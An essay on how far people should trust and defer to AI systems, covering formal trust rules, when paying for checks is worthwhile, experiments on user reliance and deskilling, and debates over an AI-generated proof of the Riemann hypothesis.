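E(X | the source's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t.

X can be any uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and t any number. E stands for your estimate, the average of the values X might take, weighted by how likely you think each one is. So if you learn that the source expects at least 10 millimetres of rain, you should expect at least 10 millimetres too. For a yes-or-no question, learning that the source is at least 75 per cent confident should make you at least 75 per cent confident. The rule doesn't require you to match an exact figure, so it can apply to modest sources.

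The misleading app fails this test, but a modest app can pass. Suppose the app assigns a 90 per cent probability to "harmless" when the mole is harmless, and an 80 per cent probability to "dangerous" when it is dangerous. In either case its credences are closer to the truth than the man's even split, so he should be glad to base his decision on them.

Dorst and colleagues also work out how far a modest source can doubt itself and still deserve total trust. Its credences must be an average of those it would have if it learned that it was the source to defer to and those of the other sources it thinks might be the right one. The good app gives a harmless mole a 90 per cent chance of being harmless, which lies between the 100 per cent it would give if it learned its own figure and the 20 per cent it gives a dangerous mole. The misleading app gives a harmless mole 20 per cent, which is outside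 the range set by its corresponding figures of 100 and 80 per cent.

Total trust covers quantities as well as yes-or-no questions, and Dorst and colleagues found a case by computer in which this matters. It can be retold as a medical decision. A doctor thinks a patient has one of three illnesses, with probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent. A treatment would do 29 units of good for the first illness, 3 units of harm for the second and 13 units of harm for the third. By her figures, its expected benefit is −0.26, so she wouldn't give it.

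The doctor knows that an AI system has one of three sets of credences about the illnesses, but not which one. All three give the treatment an expected benefit of at least 0.3, so she can be sure that the system would recommend it. She trusts the system on every yes-or-no question about the illnesses, because learning that its confidence was above some level would raise hers to at least that level. But she still wouldn't let it choose the treatment. Total trust would require her to expect a benefit of at least 0.3 herself, and she doesn't, so by that standard she doesn't defer to the system.

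The test can also be stated in terms of accuracy instead of decisions. You totally trust a source if and only if you expect its estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Doing better on one measure, such as the squared error of its forecasts, isn't enough. An AI system can therefore score better than its user on the measure a developer publishes and still be the wrong system to decide for her.

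### Trusting a forecaster without copying her

Dorst and colleagues point out that most real deference is limited to particular questions. They also point out that on a single question you can totally trust a source without copying its figures, even if the source is not modest. Suppose a forecaster gives only four figures for the chance of rain, and this is her record over 120 days.

| Forecast | Days with this forecast | Days it rained |
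|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 |
| 25% | 70 | 21 |
| 0% | 14 | 0 |

It rained on 48 of the 120 days, so before hearing a forecast you should give rain a 40 per cent chance. When the forecaster said 75 per cent, it rained 70 per cent of the time, so you should then move to 70 per cent. She is a little too confident, so you shouldn't treat her as an expert in Elga's sense. But she passes the test for total trust about rain, because it rained on exactly 75 per cent of the days when her forecast was at least 75 per cent (27 out of 36), and on exactly 25 per cent of the days when it was at most 25 per cent.

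Suppose every day someone offers you a bet that wins £28 if it rains and loses £72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 72 per cent. If you decide without a forecast, you will refuse every time and gain nothing. If you accept the forecaster's figures as they are, you will bet on 36 days, win on 27 of them and finish £108 ahead. If you correct her 75 per cent forecasts to 70, you will bet only on the six days when she is certain of rain, and finish £168 ahead.

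Letting her decide is therefore better than deciding without her. But if you can hear her forecast first and know her record, it is better still to correct her figures and decide for yourself. The same applies to a user who can either authorise an AI system to act on its own estimates or ask for the estimates and then choose. Letting the system act can be clearly better than acting alone, but still worse than correcting its estimates for miscalibration and then choosing.

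### Two sources at once

Suppose each of the man's two apps reports either a one-third or a two-thirds chance that his mole is harmless. If he sees only one app's figure, he wants to adopt it, whichever app it is. If he sees both, he wants to take an average. Gallow proved in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* (2018) that nobody can consistently plan to do all of this unless he is certain that the two sources will agree.

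To see why, suppose the man has heard only the first app's figure, which is one-third. If the second app's figure is also one-third, his credence will stay there. If it is two-thirds, averaging the two figures equally will raise his credence to one-half. His credence now must be an average of those two possible results, weighted by how likely he thinks each is. Unless he is sure that the apps agree, that average is above one-third, which conflicts with his plan to adopt the first app's figure exactly.

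Gallow suggests two solutions. The man could stop copying either app when he hears it alone. In Gallow's numerical example, a report of one-third from one source moves the listener to about 42 per cent, so the other source can still move him in either direction. Or he could rank the apps and always follow the higher-ranked one. In the example of this approach, hearing only the lower-ranked source leaves the listener at 50 per cent whatever it reports.

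A better response is to question whether to average at all. In *How to serve two epistemic masters*, Schwarz argues that no single rule should settle every disagreement, because the right answer depends on what each source's figure is based on. Two investigators who have examined different evidence might each be 80 per cent confident that Jones committed a crime. Someone who hears both should probably be more than 80 per cent confident, but any average of the two figures is 80 per cent.

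Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend Gallow's result, for sources with a finite list of possible figures, to any method that always puts the combined figure strictly between two different ones. They also give an example in which a listener can copy each of two sources singly by combining their figures, a and b, like this:

ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

Figures of 60 and 70 per cent combine to give 78 per cent. This calculation is correct for someone who started at even odds and whose two sources rely on independent evidence. It gives 94 per cent for the investigators, but it would be badly wrong for two apps that share most of their errors.

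The conflict can also be too small to matter. In another of Wroński and Gyenis's examples, the two sources differ only 4 per cent of the time. A listener who averages them can match one source exactly and miss the other's figures by 0.2 percentage points.

### When the rules ask too much

All of these rules assume that the user already has credences about what a source might report and what each report would mean. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, considers someone who doesn't. She opens a weather app and finds, to her surprise, a 30 per cent chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. The textbook calculation is

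P(hurricane | report) = P(report | hurricane) × P(hurricane) ÷ P(report).

She has probably never thought about hurricanes in London, let alone how likely this app was to report exactly 30 per cent. Roussos adds that if the app is reliable, her uninformed guesses about hurricanes shouldn't affect the answer much.

Roussos therefore leaves the report out of the calculation. The user simply sets her credence in a hurricane to 0.3 and then adjusts her other beliefs to fit. If she thinks she is 90 per cent likely to be late for work in a hurricane and 10 per cent likely otherwise, her new credence in being late is

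0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34.

The second step comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who devised it for experiences that are hard to put into words, such as glimpsing the colour of a cloth by candlelight. It also works when the answer raises a possibility the user had never considered, such as a hurricane. If she had given rain and sunshine 50 per cent each, she now gives the hurricane 30 per cent and rain and sunshine 35 per cent each.

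Experts often report what would follow if something else were true, a case Roussos also covers. For example, a woman believes that her lifetime risk of ovarian cancer is 4 per cent. A genetic counsellor tells her that the risk is 23 per cent for women with a certain mutation, which one person in a thousand has. She should accept 23 per cent as her risk if she has the mutation, but until she gets her test result, her overall risk is only about 4.02 per cent.

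This method is much closer to what people can do, but it applies only after they have decided that a source is reliable. Hurricanes hardly ever reach London, so a 30 per cent forecast of one is itself some evidence that the app is faulty. Roussos limits the method to reports that raise no such suspicion. The method also doesn't work when sources contradict each other. If one app reports 30 per cent and another 60, a user who defers to each in turn will end up with whichever figure she read last. Roussos concedes this, and suggests combining the reports by some other method first.

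### When a check is worth its price

Even a user with exactly the right credence still has to decide whether to act on the answer or find out more. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worth buying when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of the check. L should include only harm that the check would prevent. If a mistake would come to light next week before doing any damage, a check today saves nothing.

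Suppose each bird that the birdwatcher misidentifies costs her survey £1,000, and that for £100 a specialist will visit the site and settle the question for certain. The app is wrong about 4.5 per cent of the recordings on which she agrees with it, so the expected loss on each of these is about £45. It is wrong about 20.6 per cent of those on which she disagrees, and the expected loss there is about £206. She should pay for a visit only when she disagrees with the app. Over 1,000 recordings, the possible policies cost:

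| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | £0 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Check everything | £100,000 | £0 | £100,000 |
| Check only disagreements | £34,000 | £30,000 | £64,000 |

Her ear was never good enough to overrule the app, but it saves the survey £36,000 by showing where to send the specialist.

This policy is best only if a mistake costs between about £486 and £2,200. If it costs less, she shouldn't check even when she and the app disagree. If it costs more, she should check every recording, including those they agree on.

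High stakes can make a check worthwhile even when an answer is very probably right. Suppose a dermatologist's appointment would cost the man £100, and he would pay £200,000 to avoid a missed melanoma. If he is 98 per cent confident that his mole is harmless, the expected loss from skipping the appointment is £4,000. Skipping it would make sense only if he were more than 99.95 per cent confident. By the rule of three, it would take at least 6,000 all-clears without a missed melanoma to support an error rate as low as 0.05 per cent.

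An AI's overconfidence leads people to skip checks they should buy. If an app reports 75 per cent confidence but is right only 70 per cent of the time, a user with £1,000 at stake will think the expected loss is £250 when it is £300, so she will turn down a £270 check that is worth buying.

Most checks are imperfect. Suppose the birdwatcher can pay for a second app instead of the specialist. It is also right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the first app's. When she disagrees with the first app, the odds are 27 to 7 that the first app is right. If the second app contradicts the first, those odds fall to 3 to 7 and she should change her answer. Because it might change her answer, the second app is worth about £106 per recording, barely more than a £100 fee.

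When she and the first app agree, the odds are 21 to 1 that they are right. A contrary verdict from the second app would lower the odds only to 7 to 3, so she would keep her answer either way. If she can't use the result for anything else, the second app is worth nothing to her in these cases. But if she can also consult the specialist, a contrary verdict raises the chance of error to 30 per cent and the expected loss to £300, which justifies a £100 visit. The second app is then worth up to about £27 for each recording on which she and the first app agree.

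If the birdwatcher checks only the recordings on which she and the app disagree, she will never find the 30 errors they share, and she won't notice if an update to the app raises that number to 60. The checks will also make the app look less accurate than it is, because it is right about only 79 per cent of those recordings. She should therefore also have the specialist check a random sample of the recordings on which they agree. Fifty such checks would cost £5,000 and on average reveal two or three errors. If they revealed eight, she would have good reason to start checking the agreements as well.

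## How people defer when an AI is at hand

The birdwatcher consults the specialist only when the app is likely enough to be wrong. Researchers have tested whether ordinary users are as selective, usually by counting two kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

Those definitions depend on facts people may not have. Someone who sensibly follows a very reliable source will still sometimes accept incorrect advice. It is fairer to judge people by whether they follow accurate sources more than inaccurate ones and rely less on an answer that shows signs of a mistake.

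### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They measured it in three experiments with 1,372 people, registering their predictions in advance. Participants each got seven reasoning problems, all of which had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

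In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot on each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People who worked alone got 46 per cent of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71 per cent right when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half the problems, and when they did, they adopted 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

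People accepted the chatbot's right answers only slightly more often than its wrong ones. At those rates, if a chatbot is right half the time, about 54 per cent of the answers people accept will be right. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and people who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. On a problem without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent when the chatbot was right, and from 20 to 12 per cent when it was wrong. So hurried people with a correct chatbot did much better than unhurried people on their own, although the frequent users had chosen to use it and may have differed in other ways. The time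 limit didn't make people consult the chatbot more often.

### Whether following it was a mistake

If you have good reason to think a source is usually right, it is reasonable to follow it, even when it turns out to be wrong. The participants had no particular reason to suspect someone had told the chatbot to give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave accept part of this objection, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy with a statistically superior system.

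Their figures support the objection more than the term "surrender" suggests. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. At those rates, people would gain on average from any chatbot that got more than about 36 per cent of such problems right. The chatbot in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and its users still did slightly better than people who worked alone.

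However, the answers were easy to check. Anyone who tries a price of 10p for the ball finds that the bat costs £1.10 and the total is £1.20. But nothing in the first experiment depended on getting the answer right, so people had little reason to check. The experiment shows how little people scrutinise an AI's answers when mistakes have no consequences, but it doesn't show that they were foolish.

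### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to remove this objection by making the advice bad. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. A language model that has learned mainly from text is likely to get such details wrong, and the one they used almost always did. Participants could decline to answer any question.

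In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without the AI and 6 per cent when they could consult it. In the second main experiment, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 but lowered the share of questions they answered correctly from 28 to 10 per cent. The AI's answers must therefore have replaced some correct answers that people would have given without it. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it now often does in search engines, and the share of questions that people declined fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

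Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, answering earns money on average only if you are more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who could consult the AI declined only 2 per cent of the questions and got 17 per cent right, so they lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without it.

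People who could consult the AI were about 74 per cent confident on average, though, and someone that confident should answer. Their mistake was overconfidence, which led them to say "I don't know" too rarely. People without the AI were 38 per cent confident on average but still answered 79 per cent of the questions, so some of their guesses were bad bets by their own estimates.

In this design, deference can't be defended on the ground that people gain from it overall, because participants did worse. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the drop in declined questions can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable, but whether a person is being sensible depends on what she knows about it, and participants had no obvious way to know how bad this one was at film details. Trusting it was not unreasonable, since three stronger models that the researchers tried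 failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments also can't show what happens when the AI is usually right. In that case, people should say "I don't know" less often.

### When the AI shows its reasoning

Many AI systems display a "chain of thought", the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, or a summary of it. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this text encourages users to defer in two stages. First, phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system seem like a thinker that could make a judgment for them. Deference then becomes likely if users also believe that the machine is the better thinker. Seeming to think isn't enough, since we know that other people think and still wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug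 dose. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons.

Their argument is conceptual, and experiments on displayed reasoning only partly support it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 high school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group saw something different alongside the answers.

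| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the AI's full reasoning made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. This doesn't support their conclusion that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion better. Participants also rated this argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards. Arguments on both sides appear to have worked best, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance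 could easily produce a difference of seven points.

Seeing an AI's reasoning probably helps people most when they can test its steps. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people questions from a law-school admission test, with answers from an AI that was right on six out of ten. People who saw only its answers got 49 per cent right, while those who also saw its explanations got 73 per cent right, better than the AI itself. Explanations didn't help on puzzles about visual patterns. Readers can check an explanation of a logic question against the question's wording, but it may be harder to match a verbal description to a pattern of shapes. Each group had only 20 people, but the gain on the logic questions was large.

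Readers also find some flaws much harder to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to look for errors in an AI's reasoning about moral situations. About two-thirds of the readers noticed a contradiction or an invented detail when there was one, but only 39 per cent noticed a missing step. Confident wording cut by about 40 per cent the odds that a reader would report an error, but didn't change how much readers said they trusted the system. Asking users whether they trust an AI is therefore a poor way to find out how carefully they read its answers.

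### Ignoring better advice

People also reject advice they should take. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, though the two overlapped. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) adds that the radiologists knew the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, yet many overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

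That recommendation helps the case for preemption, because people who weigh an AI's answer badly can do worse than people who simply adopt it.

Cohen and colleagues found something similar when 27 people solved visual puzzles, first alone and then with an AI's answer in front of them. The participants read on screen that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. They got 37 per cent right alone and 50 per cent with the AI. If the 76 per cent figure held for these puzzles, they would have done far better by copying every AI answer. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI.

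It is harder to say whether forecasters underweight AI advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates that people revising their forecasts moved 65 per cent of the way towards one AI system's advice and 55 per cent of the way towards another's. Both figures are high compared with the third or so that Marcoccia and colleagues describe as typical for advice in general. But how far a forecaster should move depends on how accurate the AI is relative to the forecaster. If their errors are independent and the AI's typical error is half the size of the forecaster's, the forecaster should move 80 per cent of the way.

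The same people can defer both too little and too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 71 per cent of questions correctly alone and 83 per cent with a language model. They rejected the model's correct advice 36 per cent of the time when their own answer was wrong, and gave up their own correct answer 35 per cent of the time when the model was wrong.

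Supporting citations made physicians much more likely to follow the model's advice, whether or not it was correct. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 34 per cent when it didn't. Those who had been right gave way to incorrect advice 65 per cent of the time with a citation and 8 per cent without one.

A user may also listen selectively when two systems disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems and rarely made either mistake overall. But when a team's answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team rejected the correct advice 65 per cent of the time. The man with the mole could do the same with his two apps if he already hopes the mole is harmless.

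### Loss of skill

Even if deference gives people better answers today, it may leave them less able to work without the AI later. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths that could become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting such growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

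Shaw and Nave cite the study as evidence that repeated deference can erode doctors' unaided performance. That is plausible, but the study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients or other changes in the doctors' work during those months may explain the result. The result also doesn't show that the AI harmed patients overall, because it excludes patients whose doctors used the AI.

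In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), some software engineering students described a cycle of growing dependence on AI. They stopped evaluating its output, turned to it again when they got stuck, and came to feel that they lacked the knowledge to do some of the work themselves. This evidence is self-reported, and it doesn't show whether the students lost skills or never acquired them. Never acquiring them may be the bigger danger for beginners.

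Lange argues that weighing an AI's answers with your own reasons helps to preserve skill, and the birdwatcher's example shows what that skill can be worth. By checking only the recordings on which she and the app disagreed, she kept the cost of checks and errors to £64,000. Suppose she relies on the app for a few years and her own accuracy slips from 70 to 60 per cent, while the app's stays the same. The same policy would then cost £82,000, because she would disagree with the app more often and they would both be wrong about 40 recordings instead of 30. At 50 per cent she would be guessing, so using her own judgement to choose which recordings to check would no longer help her find the app's mistakes or save her any money.

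### What improves reliance

The evidence is strongest for feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about subjects like physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants consistently argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistants went on to persuade them 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without feedback, the helpful assistants persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful ones 48 per cent, so people deferred no more to the reliable assistants than to the unreliable ones.

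Reliance tended to start high and fall when people saw evidence of mistakes, so feedback protects users better against a bad assistant than against a fairly good one. Users can spot an assistant that is always wrong after a few questions. If it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, its first mistake comes after about 20 answers on average, and a user may need hundreds of answers to learn which kinds of question it gets wrong.

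In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, about half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for the other participants, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. If the chatbot were right half the time, this would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from about 52 to 62 per cent. Even with pay and feedback, though, participants still followed most of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave didn't test pay and feedback separately, so it is unclear which one helped.

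Pay alone had a smaller effect on people answering the film questions. In an experiment that reminded participants of the stakes before every question, pay reduced the number of times they consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. It raised the share of questions they answered correctly from 11 to 16 per cent and the share they declined to answer from 2 to 8 per cent. The stakes were only 10 cents a question. Larger stakes might have more effect, but they would be of limited use to people who can't tell which answers are wrong.

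Answering before you see the AI's view should keep your errors more independent of the AI's, but the evidence for doing this is weaker. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier work on "cognitive forcing", which includes this and other ways of making people think before they accept an answer, and says that it may curb over-reliance but require more effort. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, however, all the participants answered first, and without feedback they still couldn't tell good assistants from bad ones. Cohen and colleagues' puzzle-solvers also answered first, and they stuck with too many of their own wrong answers. Committing to an answer may protect people from an AI's mistakes partly by making them less willing to accept its corrections.

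Feedback could also help with this, because it shows people how often they are right when they disagree with the AI. Doctors may learn the right answer years too late for it to teach them much, but a clinic could use old cases. Before using an app on new patients, a family doctor could practice on a few hundred photographs of moles that had already been biopsied. For each one, she would make her own judgment, see the app's answer, decide whether to change her mind, and then learn the biopsy result.

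## What an answer is worth without understanding

A family doctor can learn how often an app is right about moles by practising on old photographs, yet she may still have no idea why it calls one mole harmless and another suspicious. The rules for deference are meant to give her a true answer that she has good reason to believe, and she can have that without understanding. How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what she wants to do with the answer. Many mathematicians and moral philosophers think it matters a great deal in their subjects.

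### Knowing that and understanding why

A person can know a fact in isolation, but understanding means grasping how facts are connected. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, illustrate the difference with the fall of Constantinople. A student could memorise that crusaders sacked the city, that the Ottoman Turks rose to power and that Constantine XI was the last emperor, but she doesn't understand why the city fell unless she sees how these facts fit together.

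Understanding shows in what a person can do. A dermatologist who understands why a growth is harmless can explain it in her own words, say what would change her mind, and apply the same reasoning to a growth unlike any she has seen. The man with the mole can do none of this, even if the app gives him a reason. If the reason given is that the mole is only an overgrowth of ordinary skin cells, he can repeat this to his sister, but it won't help him judge the new spot on his back.

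A patient who asks an AI about a mole has one decision to make, so a true answer is nearly all he needs. His doctor sees moles every week, and if she understood why the answer was right, she could use what she learned on the next patient.

### Whether anyone can be told why

Landes and colleagues imagine that Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices rain. He can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window. She learns the same fact either way. Landes and colleagues call it deference if she takes his word for it, and inspiration if he gets her to look for herself.

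The philosopher Alison Hills argues that people can get knowledge by deferring to others but have to form understanding on their own. A historian can tell a student every event that led to the fall of Constantinople, but the student still has to work out for herself how they are connected.

Students have to do their own thinking even in a good lesson. A teacher explains a point, sets an exercise and corrects the mistakes, and the student would probably not have understood the point without that help. So Hills's point counts against bare answers more than against any particular kind of source. A language model can also explain the same thing in many ways and answer follow-up questions.

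The reasons a model gives may not match the computation behind its answer. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict the model's mistakes, but it matters less to someone using an app to learn about moles. He can learn from a correct explanation of why some moles are harmless, even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the model. The explanation does have to be correct, though, and readers often fail to notice a missing step. He can test his understanding by classifying new photographs without the app.

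### What mathematicians wanted from a proof

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that for most of the history of mathematics, convincing people of a result meant explaining it, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it. Proof checkers can now convince people of a result without explaining it. Hardly anyone had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so when the checkers accepted Alpöge and Claude's proof, mathematicians became certain of something they already believed. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard told The New York Times. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he was "super excited" to see the question settled but called an AI's proof of it "slightly unsatisfying".

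Mathematicians prized the problem because they were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, Tao said in a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In October he compared open problems to lighthouses, The Indian Express reports, because they guide explorers but are not the destination. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports his view that slow human proofs have useful side effects, because the people working on them become experts, find new directions for research and record the dead ends. An AI can skip all of this by going straight from the question to the result.

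Tao also makes a harsher comparison, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He says that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from such work, and that it is like strip-mining, which takes the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because the ideas in the Riemann proof are still there for anyone to study.

A solved problem attracts less effort. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes adding his best theorem to the last slide of a conference talk as an informal remark. He had already left academia and never wrote out the proof. He hoped a young mathematician would, but later decided that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's incentive to do so. Hundreds of machine-made theorems could have that effect on whole fields. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners declared in *A Severe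 Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that AI companies are harming mathematics by using its problems as benchmarks.

Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released a proof he didn't fully understand. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who tells his students that understanding is the goal, defended him, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin." Calegari borrowed the image of a library that holds every possible book, and said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof in it and had never claimed to have written it in the traditional way.

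Calegari seems right about this. If Alpöge had kept the proof to himself until he understood it, everyone else would have started later.

### Using a result that nobody can explain

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doesn't think the proof is mathematics. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to a helicopter flying to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but have nothing to do with mountaineering. But mountaineers climb for the sake of climbing, whereas many people who use mathematics only want the result.

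The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy told the Financial Times, as summarised in Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that he would otherwise probably have died without knowing the answer. In October, a proof from OpenAI simplified the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London. Kim told the newspaper he was glad to have the problem solved but didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which he said left everything in a very strange position. His supervisor, Ana Caraiani, regards the Riemann proof as largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, but she still thinks it important to know why an answer is right as well as what it is.

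A true result can be useful the moment it arrives if somebody has already prepared a use for it. Reams of earlier work hold only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* notes, and all of it became firmer at once. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test of whether a number is prime, and proved that it never fails if a generalised form of the hypothesis holds. Alpöge and Claude's proof covers that form too. Anyone could run the test before November 2026, and now its answers are guaranteed, though the people running it don't have to read a line of the proof. (The practical gain is small, because mathematicians already had a slower test that needs no such assumption.)

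Without understanding, finding a use for an answer is harder when nobody has prepared one. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Suppose a hospital manager asks an oracle how many beds the hospital needs for an average day, and the oracle correctly answers 100. If she provides 100 beds, she may run short on nearly half of all days. She needed to ask about busy days, and someone who understood how demand varies would have told her so. "Inseparable" is too strong, given Miller's test and Kim's research, but better answers won't fix the problem Cohn identifies.

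Schliesser also argues that understanding matters even to people who care only about correct answers, because someone skilled has to check answers at the frontier of research. As AI systems solve the easier problems, people understand the subject less well, and checking gets harder and more expensive. Proof checkers reduce this cost in mathematics but don't remove it.

### Rewriting the proof for people

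Alpöge expected from the start that the Riemann proof would be "massively simplified", according to the announcement that Zvi reproduces. It took five days. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the 17 million lines of code to about 76,000, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. They also published a version of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be easier to read. At the rate of one line a minute that made the original more than 140 years' work, the compact version would take less than eight months and the readable one two and a half years. (Alpöge had also announced a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he said that this was a joke.)

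Even when shortened, the proof is still code, and Rubinstein has been turning it into ordinary mathematics with the help of three AI systems. His account had reached 265 pages by late November, with several intermediate results still missing. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an analysis in which he sets out the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a much simpler example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 can only be zero. Two other prose reconstructions run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of both, and nobody has yet reviewed either in full.

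So the lack of understanding may be temporary, and AI systems are helping to supply what they left out. But on 29 November, nine days after the announcement, the company Axiom Math said it had extended the method to further families of zeta functions, taking three outside theorems as axioms. Extending a result used to be good evidence that somebody understood it. If machines can also extend results, mathematics could keep growing for a long time while human understanding falls further behind.

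### Taking moral advice

Nobody thinks less of Kim for using a theorem he can't explain, but many philosophers think there is something wrong with relying on someone else's moral verdict in the same way. Suppose Nadia discovers that a colleague has been padding his expenses, and an AI tells her to speak to him before reporting him. She does so only because the AI told her to, so when he asks why she came to him first, she can't explain. A month later another colleague conceals a safety fault, and she can't tell whether the same advice applies.

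Hills would say that Nadia did the right thing but did not grasp the reasons that made it right. Hills thinks that acting well in the full sense requires moral understanding, which enables people to justify themselves to others and deal with new cases. People who only defer can't reliably do either. Landes and colleagues report related arguments from Howell and Fileva. Howell thinks that someone who becomes vegan solely because a philosopher friend says it is right doesn't appreciate what was wrong with her earlier behaviour, and misses the practice that virtue requires. Fileva argues that everyone has a duty to the community to help work out how to live. A person who leaves this to others free-rides on their efforts, and leaves fewer people to notice when a moral authority goes wrong.

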